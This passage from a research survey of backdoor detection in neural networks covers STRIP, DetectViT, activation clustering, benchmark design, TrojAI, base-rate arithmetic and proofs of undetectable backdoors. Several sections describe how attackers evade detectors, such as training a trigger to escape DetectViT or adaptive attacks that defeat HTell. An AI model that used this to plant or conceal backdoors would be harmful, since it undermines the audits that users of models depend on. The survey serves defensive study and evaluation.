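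AMDET looks for a change observed in poisoned encoders. When a text contains the trigger, the internal vectors of all its words become alike, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. The encoder concentrates its attention on the trigger, so the trigger's meaning overrides everything else. AMDET therefore favours inserted vectors that have this effect, and it doesn't need to know the attacker's target.

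The search also found vectors like this in OpenAI's official CLIP, which nobody is known to have poisoned. AMDET tries to filter out such natural cases by examining how the search loss changes around the recovered vector. On 3,600 poisoned and clean models, its F1 score, which combines the share of backdoors caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 89.9%. The tests covered only fixed triggers that work on any text.

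Some backdoors don't fit neatly into either group. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) discovered an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a widely used collection of captioned images, and found that a popular open-source version of CLIP had learned it. The model may have learned it much as it would a planted backdoor, from repeated examples in its training data. A detector that examines the trigger's features could reasonably report this backdoor as planted, since the model contains no record of whether anyone put it there on purpose.

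## Can a running classifier tell a triggered input from an adversarial or unfamiliar one?

An input-level detector checks each input as it arrives, so it can reject a triggered photograph even if nobody has found the backdoor. Unlike many model-level detectors, it doesn't need one class to stand out from the rest. Ideally, it would also distinguish triggered images from images with single-input perturbations and photographs of unfamiliar objects, because only a planted trigger is a sign that someone has tampered with the model.

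### Blending an image with others

One way to separate these cases is to blend the input with other images and check whether its label survives. Take the poisoned three-class network, in which the trigger switches on a third coordinate u and w₃ is (−0.5, −0.87, 2). Suppose that a strong trigger sets u to 2, and that an equal blend of two images averages their features, which is only roughly true of deep networks. A tester who blends four kinds of input with a typical clean image of each class would get these labels:

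| Input | Blended with class 1 | Blended with class 2 | Blended with class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image of class 1 | 1 | Tie between 1 and 2 | Tie between 1 and 3 |
| Class 1 image with the trigger | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Class 1 image that a perturbation has pushed just into class 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar image with features near zero | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The triggered image stays in class 3 because half of the trigger's effect is still enough to determine the label. The perturbed image is so close to the boundary that the other picture determines the label, as it does for the unfamiliar image. Blending can therefore reveal a strong trigger, but it can't distinguish a perturbed image from an unfamiliar one.

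A trigger that sets u to 1 also makes the classifier put the original image in class 3, but it fails when the tester blends that image with one from class 1. Some triggers may therefore work well on ordinary images but fail on some blends.

### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built a detector on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Blend the incoming image with N clean images, chosen at random from a set that the user has kept aside.
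2. Run each blend through the network and compute the entropy of the class probabilities, H = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c.
3. Average the N entropies.
4. Flag the input if the average is below a threshold.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If the network gives one class a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits. If it gives three classes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.49 bits. Blends of a triggered image should mostly have low entropy, as in the first example, and blends of a clean image should have higher entropy.

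The user sets the threshold using only clean images, so that about 1% of them fall below it. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and the threshold was 0.28. With 100 blends per input, STRIP missed none of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs. On handwritten digits with a small white square as the trigger, it missed 1.85% of the triggered images.

The formula measures how confident the network is about each blend, but not whether its predictions agree across blends. If the network is 99% sure of "ship" for one blend and 99% sure of "dog" for the next, the average entropy is as low as if it were 99% sure of "bird" every time. This may explain the weaker result on digits, where clean images had a mean entropy of only 0.196, leaving less room for a threshold between clean and triggered images.

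STRIP can detect some backdoors that defeat model-level tests. Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in one CIFAR-10 network, each with a different target class, so no class would stand out as the only target. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean images, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the triggered images for any target. It also detected a trigger made of a faint cartoon covering the whole image, although the highest entropy of a triggered image (0.0024) was close to the lowest of a clean one (0.0035).

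Source-specific backdoors are harder to detect. In another network, the trigger worked on 98% of images from seven source classes, but on only 20% of ships and 12% of trucks. Blending in a ship or truck could therefore weaken the trigger. The entropies of triggered and clean images were still distributed differently, but Gao and colleagues concluded that a user without examples of triggered images would probably miss the attack.

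### Why natural triggers get through

Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on the natural triggers they had found in 20 ImageNet models. They set the threshold to reject 1% of clean images, then ran 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images through each model. STRIP accepted fewer than 20% of triggered images in only three models for patches that work on images from any class, in one model for patches that work on one source class, and in none for triggers that change the features of the whole image.

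One explanation is that a natural trigger uses features the model has learned from ordinary images. The clean images in a blend contain similar features, which compete with the trigger. A planted patch doesn't resemble anything in those images.

Natural triggers may also have less excess strength, like the weaker trigger in the three-class network. Poisoned training keeps raising the target's probability on stamped images, whereas a search for a natural trigger is designed to find the smallest pattern that works. Comparing how much planted and natural triggers raise the target's logit before blending would help separate the two explanations.

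An attacker who finds a natural trigger in a downloaded model can therefore often get past STRIP. Because STRIP often misses natural triggers, an alarm from persistently low entropy suggests that the trigger was planted.

### Changing the image in other ways

Other detectors alter the input without blending it. TeCo applies common corruptions, such as blurring, and measures how robust the predicted label is to each one. It flags images for which this robustness varies unusually widely across corruptions, since a trigger may still work after one corruption but not another. According to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), TeCo needs neither class probabilities nor extra clean images. Scale-Up multiplies the pixel values by different factors and checks how the label changes.

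A triggered image can be more or less stable than a clean one, depending on what the tester changes. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) presents TRACE, a test for networks that locate and label objects in a scene. TRACE looks for images whose results are unusually stable when the background changes but unusually unstable when the foreground does. Like STRIP, TeCo and Scale-Up, it doesn't need the training data.

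These consistency tests can work poorly on vision transformers. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on three attacks that use optimised patches. The table gives the share of triggered images each detector caught, then the share of clean images it wrongly flagged.

| Attack | TeCo | Scale-Up | DetectViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 78%, 62% | 89%, 31% | 100%, 1.6% |
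| TrojViT | 55%, 52% | 85%, 42% | 91%, 5.9% |
| BadCLIP | 99%, 40% | 92%, 65% | 100%, 0.2% |

TeCo and Scale-Up would reject between about a third and two thirds of ordinary images, which is impractical for most uses.

DetectViT examines the network's attention without altering the image. Each layer of a vision transformer has several attention heads, which determine how much information the summary token takes from each square of the image. On clean images, different heads usually focus on different places. A conspicuous patch draws nearly all of them to the same squares, so the average cosine similarity between their attention patterns is high. A faint pattern over the whole image affects the heads unequally, so some concentrate on a few squares while others spread their attention widely. DetectViT measures each head's spread with entropy and flags an image if either the average cosine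 similarity or the variation in entropy between heads is too high.

It sets both thresholds three standard deviations above the mean for a small set of clean images, which can come from an unrelated collection. The results in the table used 128 wildlife photographs. With 128 food photographs instead, detection rates stayed high, but the share of clean images wrongly flagged rose to between 9% and 12% on the same three attacks.

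An attention test also can't show that someone planted a backdoor. TrojViT alters only the final classification layer, so its patch attracts attention in an encoder that the attack left unchanged. DetectViT would presumably flag a similar patch on a clean network, and the paper suggests that its signals could also detect adversarial examples.

When an attacker trained BadCLIP to avoid both warning signs, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to 15%. BadViT still succeeded every time, but the model's clean accuracy fell from 83% to 41% and DetectViT still caught every triggered image. Huang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the warning signs without destroying the attack. But BadVision, an attack with a faint pattern, escaped detection completely when its training penalised only the variation in entropy. Its success rate fell from 99% to 35%, which could still do serious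 harm.

### Looking for two groups in the training data

Activation clustering examines the training images, so it does need the training data, including any poisoned examples. It doesn't need a separate set of trusted images. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, describe these steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
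2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. For each label separately, compress the activations to fewer dimensions and divide them into two clusters.
4. Check whether either cluster looks poisoned.

The method relies on the network using different features to reach the same label. The network classifies a real speed-limit sign by its usual features, but it gives a poisoned stop sign the same label based on the trigger and the features of a stop sign. In the experiments, more than 99% of poisoned examples ended up in a different cluster from the genuine ones.

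Step 3 produces two clusters even for a clean class, so the last step is essential. A simple check is to compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while in a poisoned class one cluster was about as large as the poisoned share. This check can fail if the attacker poisons too much of the class. For example, relabelling 10% of CIFAR-10 as the target class makes about half of that class's training images poisoned, so the two clusters would be about equal, as in a clean class.

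A slower check is to retrain the network without a suspicious cluster and then use it to classify the images in that cluster. The method treats the cluster as poisoned if l/p is below 1, where l is the number of images that get their training label and p is the number that get the most common other label. Suppose the removed cluster contains 100 images labelled "speed limit", and the new network classifies 10 of them as "speed limit" and 85 as "stop". The ratio is 0.12, which suggests that the images are really stop signs.

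Activation clustering can also handle all-to-all backdoors because it examines each label separately. Chen and colleagues tested it on digits where the trigger caused each digit to be classified as the next one. A natural backdoor leaves no poisoned cluster to find, and Tao and colleagues found that the method failed to identify images with natural triggers.

### Detectors designed for adversarial examples

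Jin and colleagues applied four detectors designed for single-input perturbations to images with planted triggers:

- **Weight noise** adds random noise to the network's weights many times and counts how often the label changes.
- **Layer switching** predicts a label from the activations of each layer and looks for unusual changes between layers.
- **Kernel density** measures how close the image's features are to those of clean images with the same predicted label.
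- **Local dimensionality** compares the distances to the nearest such images in several layers.

Each row of the table comes from a test of one backdoored network. The first number is the AUC for telling adversarial images from clean ones, and the second is the AUC for triggered images.

| Network and trigger | Weight noise | Layer switching | Kernel density | Local dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
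| Digits, white square | 0.98, 0.93 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.85, 1.00 | 0.93, 0.97 |
| Traffic signs, white square | 0.94, 0.82 | 0.85, 0.96 | 0.80, 0.99 | 0.91, 0.99 |
| Faces, square | 0.92, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.81, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.88 |
| Faces, watermark over the image | 0.85, 0.81 | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.85, 0.76 |

Most of the detectors designed for adversarial images also worked well on triggered ones. Kernel density was better at finding square triggers than adversarial images. The square triggers had moved images further from the clean ones in feature space than the adversarial perturbations had. Most detectors were worse at finding the watermark trigger than the square one.

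Adding noise to the classifier's weights was the most useful way to tell the two attacks apart. Light noise changed the predicted labels of many adversarial images but few others. Heavier noise changed the labels of most clean images, while triggered images usually kept theirs. Jin and colleagues therefore test for adversarial images with light noise first, then for triggers with heavier noise. The other detectors react similarly to both attacks, so they can flag an input without identifying the type of attack.

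Two further methods failed on triggers because they assume that altering a malicious image easily changes its label. One smooths the image or reduces its colours and checks whether the network's confidence changes. The other repeatedly adds random noise to the image and takes the most common label. A strong trigger still works after either change, and STRIP relies on this same robustness.

The table probably shows these detectors at their best, because Jin and colleagues tuned the settings for each network and used only one kind of adversarial attack. The weight-noise test took 230 to 437 milliseconds per image, compared with less than 8 for an ordinary prediction. Triggered and adversarial images may be even harder to tell apart in a poisoned network, where Niu and colleagues found that the two can have similar features.

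### Attacking an image that already has a trigger

Another test is to run an adversarial attack on the incoming image and count the steps needed to change its label. A single-input perturbation often leaves an image just inside its new class, so a second attack should need few steps to change the label again. An image with a planted trigger should take more. Yin, Wang and colleagues found in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2025) that triggered images needed substantially more steps than clean ones, and that the attack often returned them to their original class.

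Karayalçin and colleagues found a weaker version of the same tendency in vision transformers. They ran 15 steps of PGD on triggered images, and between about 20% and 50% returned to their original class. On CIFAR-100, if the images had spread evenly over the other 99 classes, only about 1% would have returned.

The three-class network shows why this can happen. With the weaker trigger, which sets u to 1, a class 1 image has logits 1, −0.5 and 1.5. Class 1 still has the second-highest logit, and the smallest change that moves the image out of class 3 returns it to class 1. In the transformers, the attack also moved the activations against the backdoor direction in later layers, often with a cosine below −0.5. It did so even for images that ended up in another wrong class, so the attack seems to weaken the trigger's effect without always restoring the right label.

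A detector can count the steps needed to move a new image into another class, but it can't check whether the image has returned to its original class, because it doesn't have the original label. An adversarial attacker could also push an image well past the decision boundary, so that it takes as many steps to move as a triggered one.

### Do out-of-distribution detectors catch triggers?

The simplest out-of-distribution detector flags an image if its highest class probability is low. It is poorly suited to finding triggers because poisoned training makes the network give triggered images a high probability for the target class. A trigger can even make an unfamiliar image look familiar to the detector. Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) report in *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* that an ordinary patch backdoor lowered such a detector's AUC on a set of faces from 0.95 to 0.52, little better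 than guessing.

Detectors that compare features can do better, because a triggered image may have a confident label but unusual features. One such test, kernel density, detected the square triggers almost perfectly in Jin's experiments but did much worse on the watermark.

Small perturbations can fool a detector that relies on confidence. TRODO's calibration showed that they can make even a clean network more confident about unfamiliar images. An attacker can also lower the network's confidence in a familiar image so that the detector rejects it.

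Some attacks belong to more than one category. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes attacks that need both a poisoned model and a perturbation computed for the test image. In other attacks, the trigger is a natural feature of an unfamiliar image rather than an added pattern. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DetectViT can't detect these attacks, and say that existing input-level detectors have the same problem.

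## How should a detector be tested, and how well do current ones do?

Most of the detectors described so far did well in their designers' own experiments, but how informative those results are depends on which models the designers tested. If all the clean models have balanced classes and were trained the same way, a detector can score well by flagging anything unusual, including features unrelated to poisoning.

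### Choosing the test models

A good test includes clean models that resemble backdoored ones and backdoored models that differ widely from each other. Each kind of model below reveals a particular mistake by the detector.

| Models to include | Mistake they expose |
|---|---|
| Clean, with strong natural backdoors | Treating any effective trigger as a planted one |
| Clean, with and without adversarial training | Treating weakness to small perturbations as a backdoor |
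| Clean, with unequal class sizes | Treating a common class as the target |
| Clean, from many random seeds and training settings | Treating an unusual training run as poisoning |
| Backdoored, with patches, warping, blending and colour filters | Recognising only one kind of trigger |
| Backdoored, at several poisoning rates | Catching only heavy poisoning |
| Backdoored, with one source class, all of them, or a different target for each | Relying on one class that is easy to enter from everywhere |
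| Backdoored, with each class as the target in turn | Naming a class that was easy to enter anyway |

Testers can find natural backdoors by searching many clean models for small triggers. The search method should differ from the detector's, or it will select the models that are hardest for that detector.

The clean and backdoored models should also match in everything except the poisoning. If the backdoored models trained for longer, a detector could pick them out by that difference alone. Poisoning by relabelling images also enlarges the target class and adds false labels. To separate these effects from the trigger's, testers can relabel the same number of images in the training data of some clean models without adding the trigger. A detector that flags those models is reacting to class size or wrong labels.

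*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows why training settings matter. Its detector compares the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with the changes in clean reference models. The threshold is the highest score among other clean models held out of the reference group. The detector caught every backdoor in the paper. But the published false positive rate came from a single training recipe, and two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. When the detector first rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size, it flagged none of the six clean models in that experiment and still caught all the backdoored ones.

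The poisoning rate can matter just as much. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reports tests at the lowest rates that still gave effective backdoors. UNICORN's designers had reported that it detected 95% of patch backdoors with 5% of the data poisoned, but it detected 54% with 0.1% poisoned.

The same experiments varied the source classes. The table shows how often four detectors found a patch backdoor in CIFAR-10 networks and identified its target, again with 0.1% of the data poisoned and relabelled. The "contained" attack, described earlier, keeps the backdoor from spreading to other source classes.

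| Detector | All source classes | One source class | One source class, contained | Clean networks correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 90% | 94% | 48% | 72% |
| UNICORN | 54% | 80% | 56% | 52% |
| MM-BD | 82% | 66% | 40% | 86% |
| MM-BD with CSO | 92% | 96% | 70% | 96% |

All four detectors did much worse when the attacker contained the backdoor. Each percentage comes from running a detector five times on each of ten networks, with a different random starting point each time. These 50 runs are weaker evidence than runs on 50 separate networks would be, because one difficult network can make a detector fail five times.

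False positive rates also varied between datasets, so a rate measured on one is a poor guide to the rate on another. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 28% of clean networks on CIFAR-10 but 90% on 40 classes from Tiny-ImageNet. Xiang's pairwise search wrongly flagged 38% on CIFAR-10 and none on Tiny-ImageNet.

Few published tests are this varied. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on the full ImageNet. The newest of the five most commonly tested attacks dated from 2021. Most of the papers didn't discuss what the defence does when a model has no backdoor.

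### Correcting for class frequency

A class can dominate a model's predictions simply because it was common in the training data. DistScan, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, corrects for this in networks that locate and label objects. Such a network first proposes many labelled boxes and then discards most of them. DistScan counts the labels before that step on a small set of clean images. It then compares each class's share of the labels, B_c, with its share of the training data, R_c:

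D = ½ Σ_c B_c ln(B_c / M_c) + ½ Σ_c R_c ln(R_c / M_c), where M_c = (B_c + R_c) / 2

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. DistScan flags the model if D exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the training data contain 60% people, 30% cars and 10% bicycles. A clean model predicts 58% people, 31% cars and 11% bicycles, and a model with a backdoor for "bicycle" predicts 45%, 25% and 30%. If a test compares these predictions with equal shares for each class, the clean model looks more suspicious, with a divergence of 0.047 compared with 0.008 for the backdoored model. If the test instead compares them with the shares in the training data, the clean model's divergence is 0.0002 and the backdoored model's is 0.033.

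A detector's accuracy can also depend on the choice of test images. For a network called Faster R-CNN, DistScan's accuracy on one dataset rose from 68% with whole photographs to 96% with cropped pictures of single objects. The crops are closer to what that network's classifying layers receive during training.

The main experiments tested DistScan on 72 clean and 216 backdoored models. The clean models varied in learning rate, batch size and random seed, while the backdoored models varied in trigger pattern, size, position and poisoning rate. On average, DistScan detected 94% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the clean ones.

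These figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on the same models they used for testing. The threshold apparently also changed with the attack. On one dataset and network design, the same 18 clean models produced a false positive rate of 5.6% when tested against one attack and zero against two others. An auditor doesn't know which attack to expect, so couldn't adjust the threshold to suit it. The AUC, which needs no threshold, was between 0.91 and 1.00 in these tests and averaged 0.87 in 18 further settings with other attacks or network designs. The auditor also has to trust whoever supplies the class frequencies.

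### Three questions that one score can hide

A detector can flag a backdoored model for the wrong reason. Suppose it reacts to a natural trigger in 30% of all models and, independently, finds the planted trigger in 40% of backdoored ones. It will flag 58% of the backdoored models (1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58), although it finds the planted trigger in only 40%.

A test should score a detector separately on whether it correctly determines if a model has a planted backdoor, whether it identifies the target class, and whether the pattern it rebuilds is the planted one. Some detectors determine only whether a backdoor exists. These include BARBIE, which searches a network's last layers for anomalies, and the variant of HTell for all-to-all attacks.

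Naming the correct target class is good evidence that a detector has found the backdoor itself, since a random guess would be right 10% of the time with ten classes and 0.5% with 200. The CSO paper counts a detection as successful only if the detector names the correct target. An all-to-all backdoor has no single target, so testers would have to score the whole list of source and target pairs.

Even when a detector identifies the right target class, the pattern it rebuilds may not be the planted one. DF-TND's rebuilt triggers can differ from the planted ones in colour or position. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's convolutional layers, which apply the same filters across the whole image, may shift and enlarge the set of patterns that work as triggers. Testers can compare the two patterns' positions and their effects on the network's features. They can also try the rebuilt pattern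 on a clean model that was otherwise trained the same way. If it works equally well there, the search probably found a natural trigger.

### Eight detectors on the same models

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* compares HTell with seven other detectors, including BARBIE, DQ and FreeEagle, on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. DQ looks for a class with unusually high average weights in the last layer, and FreeEagle analyses the last part of the network one class at a time.

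| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 47.2% | 15.1% | No average given (over 24 hours on Tiny-ImageNet) |
| FeatureRE | 44.0% | 11.6% | 3.3 hours |
| DF-TND | 7.3% | 9.1% | 2.5 hours |
| DQ | 57.8% | 15.5% | 0.0002 seconds |
| FreeEagle | 35.0% | 12.5% | 9 minutes |
| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% | 7 minutes |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% | 1.7 hours |
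| HTell | 99.0% | 1.7% | 0.012 seconds |

Two of the totals don't match the paper's results for each dataset, which imply true positive rates of about 56% for Neural Cleanse and 8% for DF-TND. Using these rates would hardly change the order of the detectors.

BARBIE's true positive rate counts every alarm on a backdoored model, whereas the other detectors apparently got credit only if they also named the right target class, which favours BARBIE. This difference may also explain why DF-TND scored lower on backdoored models than on clean ones. It may have flagged more of the backdoored models but named the wrong class.

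DF-TND's result is very different from the AUC of 0.99 in its own 2020 paper, a figure that came from only 20 networks. The change of measure can't explain most of the difference, because the HTell researchers re-tuned the other detectors' thresholds for each dataset and network design, and with an AUC of 0.99, some threshold would have caught most backdoors with few false alarms.

Differences between the test models probably explain more. The 2020 networks had simple triggers and 10% poisoning, while the new benchmark includes up to ten kinds of attack per dataset, some with triggers that vary from image to image. The HTell evaluation also ran DF-TND, Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE on only the suspected target class for traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, which left no other classes for an outlier test to compare.

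HTell's designers also chose the benchmark, and the choice of benchmark can change a detector's score considerably. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected 32% of their backdoored models and wrongly flagged 26% of their clean ones. The CSO experiments, which two of MM-BD's designers helped run, used lower poisoning rates, but MM-BD still detected an average of 72% of backdoored models across eight attacks that used all source classes, and it wrongly flagged 14% of clean models.

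The mix of network designs may be partly responsible. In another test on CIFAR-10 from the HTell paper, MM-BD detected 88% of patch backdoors in EfficientNet but only 6% in GoogLeNet. The mix of datasets also matters. Traffic-sign networks make up 62% of the backdoored models in the benchmark, and if all four datasets counted equally, Neural Cleanse's rate would be 67%, still far below HTell's.

Calibration can also make a detector look better than it is. The researchers set the thresholds using separate models, but with the same kinds of attack as in the test. A stricter test would leave one kind of attack out of the calibration and then measure how well the detector catches it. HTell has passed a similar test. With its main settings, it caught 87 of 88 networks with two additional kinds of patch attack and wrongly flagged 3 of 88 clean ones.

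### How many alarms are real?

An auditor wants to know how likely a flagged model is to be backdoored. That depends on how common backdoors are, as well as on the detector. If q is the share of all models that are backdoored, then

share of alarms that are real = (true positive rate × q) / (true positive rate × q + false positive rate × (1 − q))

The table applies HTell's rates from the benchmark, 98.96% and 1.72%, to a collection of 100,000 models.

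| Backdoored models in the collection | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1 in 1,000) | 99 | 1,718 | 5% |
| 1,000 (1 in 100) | 990 | 1,703 | 37% |
| 50,000 (half) | 49,480 | 860 | 98% |

In the benchmark, 85% of the models are backdoored, so more than 99% of HTell's alarms were real. In a public collection where one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, about 19 out of 20 HTell alarms would be false. A BARBIE alarm there would raise the chance that a model is backdoored only from 0.10% to 0.15%.

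HTell's false positive rate is also uncertain, because it comes from 4 false alarms on 232 clean models. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 4.4%. At those rates, if one model in 1,000 were backdoored, between 2% and 17% of alarms would be real. The interval accounts only for chance variation, and it applies only if the collection's clean models resemble those in the benchmark.

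A second test can reduce false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and an auditor applies it to the 1,817 flagged models in the first row of the table. If the two tests make independent mistakes, 89 backdoored and 86 clean models remain flagged, so about half of the alarms are real. But if a strong natural backdoor sets off both tests, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

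The usual AUC doesn't show this problem because it stays the same however rare backdoors are. The area under a precision–recall curve changes with how common they are, because precision is the share of alarms that are real. Wang and colleagues calculated this area for 55 models, 5 of them backdoored, and got 0.96 for DF-TND. An auditor of a public collection would probably encounter a much smaller share of backdoored models than one in 11.

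### TrojAI's hidden test models

If designers can see the test models, they can adjust a detector until it does well on them. The TrojAI programme kept its test models hidden. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The models included image classifiers, object detectors, language models, malware detectors and reinforcement learning agents.

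In a typical detection round of the programme, the organisers released some models for training detectors and kept two other groups, test and holdout, at NIST. One round from 2020 had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. The research teams submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran on the hidden models without internet access, so the teams could not inspect those models by hand.

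Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they could still improve their test scores by trial and error. The organisers used the holdout models to check how much of the improvement was overfitting. In later rounds they released fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to test whether a detector could work with very little calibration.

The organisers also trained the models from scratch where possible, because copies fine-tuned from one original have similar weights, which makes tampering easier to spot. Some triggers worked only in a certain colour or position, and some models had up to four triggers. The organisers stamped triggers on images from other classes without changing the labels, so that the models would learn to respond to a trigger only on images from the intended source class.

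False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and many came from ordinary classification errors. The organisers therefore made the models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, which makes it easier to measure how well a detector finds planted backdoors. But a model from a public website may be less accurate and less robust, so a detector could raise more false alarms there than in TrojAI.

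The programme also had to change its scoring from cross-entropy to AUC, because teams spent considerable time adjusting their probabilities to avoid large penalties. Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability that the detector gives to the correct answer. If a detector gives a clean model a 60% chance of being backdoored, its penalty is 0.92. At 99.9%, the penalty is 6.9, although both count as the same false alarm at a 50% cut-off.

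AUC doesn't measure whether a threshold still works on new models. If a new training recipe raised every model's score by the same amount, the AUC for those models wouldn't change, but the old threshold might flag all the clean ones.

In the competitive rounds, trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. Statistical analysis of the weights was much faster, but it worked best when the models were small and the team had reference models. Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models and needed substantial changes.

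A detector can also do much worse on some kinds of trigger than it does on average. While preparing a round on Android malware classifiers, the organisers tried several existing detection methods. The best had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against the hardest kind of trigger.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers blur the line between a flawed model and a sabotaged one, because an attacker may be able to exploit either. They add that some detection methods can help find and fix such flaws. A test could therefore keep a separate count of false alarms in which the detector found a working natural trigger, since these reveal a real weakness even though nobody sabotaged the model. False alarms based on a pattern that doesn't work are of no use.

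### When the attacker knows the detector

An attacker who knows how a detector works can design a backdoor to avoid it. Only about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed had been tested against such an attacker. Defences can perform far worse in these tests than in their main reported results.

HTell caught 99% of ordinary backdoors. When the attacker tried to evade it in one way, it caught 54% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on traffic signs. Under the more effective attack described earlier, it caught only 11% and 5%. Neither attack lowered the models' accuracy on clean images by more than 1.4 percentage points on average. After the researchers adjusted HTell in response, it caught 69% to 92%, but neither attack targeted the adjusted version.

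Other detectors have held up better. MM-BD with CSO still caught at least 90% of the backdoors planted by an attack designed to defeat it, even at settings where the trigger worked every time. The detector that examines fine-tuned weights gave the same scores however heavily the attacker camouflaged the backdoor. That is weaker evidence, because the camouflage did not change the layers that determine the score. Each detector's designers also devised the attack on it, and an outsider might try harder.

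Results against an informed attacker should include the trigger's success rate and the model's clean accuracy, since a backdoor that escapes detection poses little threat if it rarely works or if it ruins the model. They should also give the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a detector can catch more backdoors by flagging more models.

Tests against simple attacks are still necessary because, as Abad and colleagues found, doing well under difficult conditions doesn't guarantee success under easy ones. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, one method for cleaning training data left an ordinary patch trigger working 93.8% of the time.

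## Can any test be guaranteed to find a backdoor?

Tests against known attacks can't show how well a detector would do against an untried one. Mathematical proofs can cover such attacks too. Researchers have proved that some backdoors escape every practical test, and that one detector will catch every trigger within certain limits.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays a company to train a classifier with two classes. A dishonest company replaces the agreed training method with one that produces a secret key along with the classifier. With the key, the company can take any input and find a small change that flips its label.

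The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the dishonest company's classifiers from honestly trained ones noticeably better than chance. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the classifier's size. A tester with query access can submit inputs and see the outputs, while a tester with full access can also read every weight.

The first theorem applies to every kind of classifier and every training method, but it only shows that the backdoor is undetectable to testers limited to querying the classifier. Someone who reads the weights might notice the added mechanism, but still couldn't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. Seeing some triggered inputs wouldn't help anyone make new ones without the key.

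Two further theorems hold even if the tester has all the weights and the training data, but only for simple networks. These networks have one hidden layer of random weights, followed by a cosine or a ReLU, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a customer who verified every training step but not the source of the random numbers could still receive a backdoored network.

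Modern image classifiers train all their layers, so these two theorems don't apply to them. Two more recent papers come closer to covering them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a proof for a restricted class of deep networks, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) offers a conjecture about standard image classifiers.

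### Do the assumptions still hold?

Each theorem from 2022 depends on some problem being hard to solve. An efficient detector for the backdoor would also solve that problem.

| What the tester can see | Classifiers covered | What must be true | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | All | One-way functions exist | Unproved, but not refuted |
| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Short vectors in general lattices are hard to find | Unproved, but not refuted |
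| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU features | Small planted cliques are hard to find | Unproved, but not refuted |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. One-way functions could not exist if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve. *Les regards se tournent vers P vs NP* (Imperatrice, 2026) describes the P versus NP question as open. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports only rumours of unpublished breakthroughs.

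A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions. In late November 2026, news emerged that Anthropic's AI had found a quantum algorithm for some lattices with extra algebraic structure. Aaronson writes in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that two widely used structured problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, while the general versions are "apparently still standing". The theorem about cosine features relies on general lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer. Other results in the same work strengthened the theoretical case that unstructured lattices are secure.

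The planted clique problem is to find a group of k points, all linked to one another, hidden in a random network of n points. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that no efficient method is known when k is much smaller than √n.

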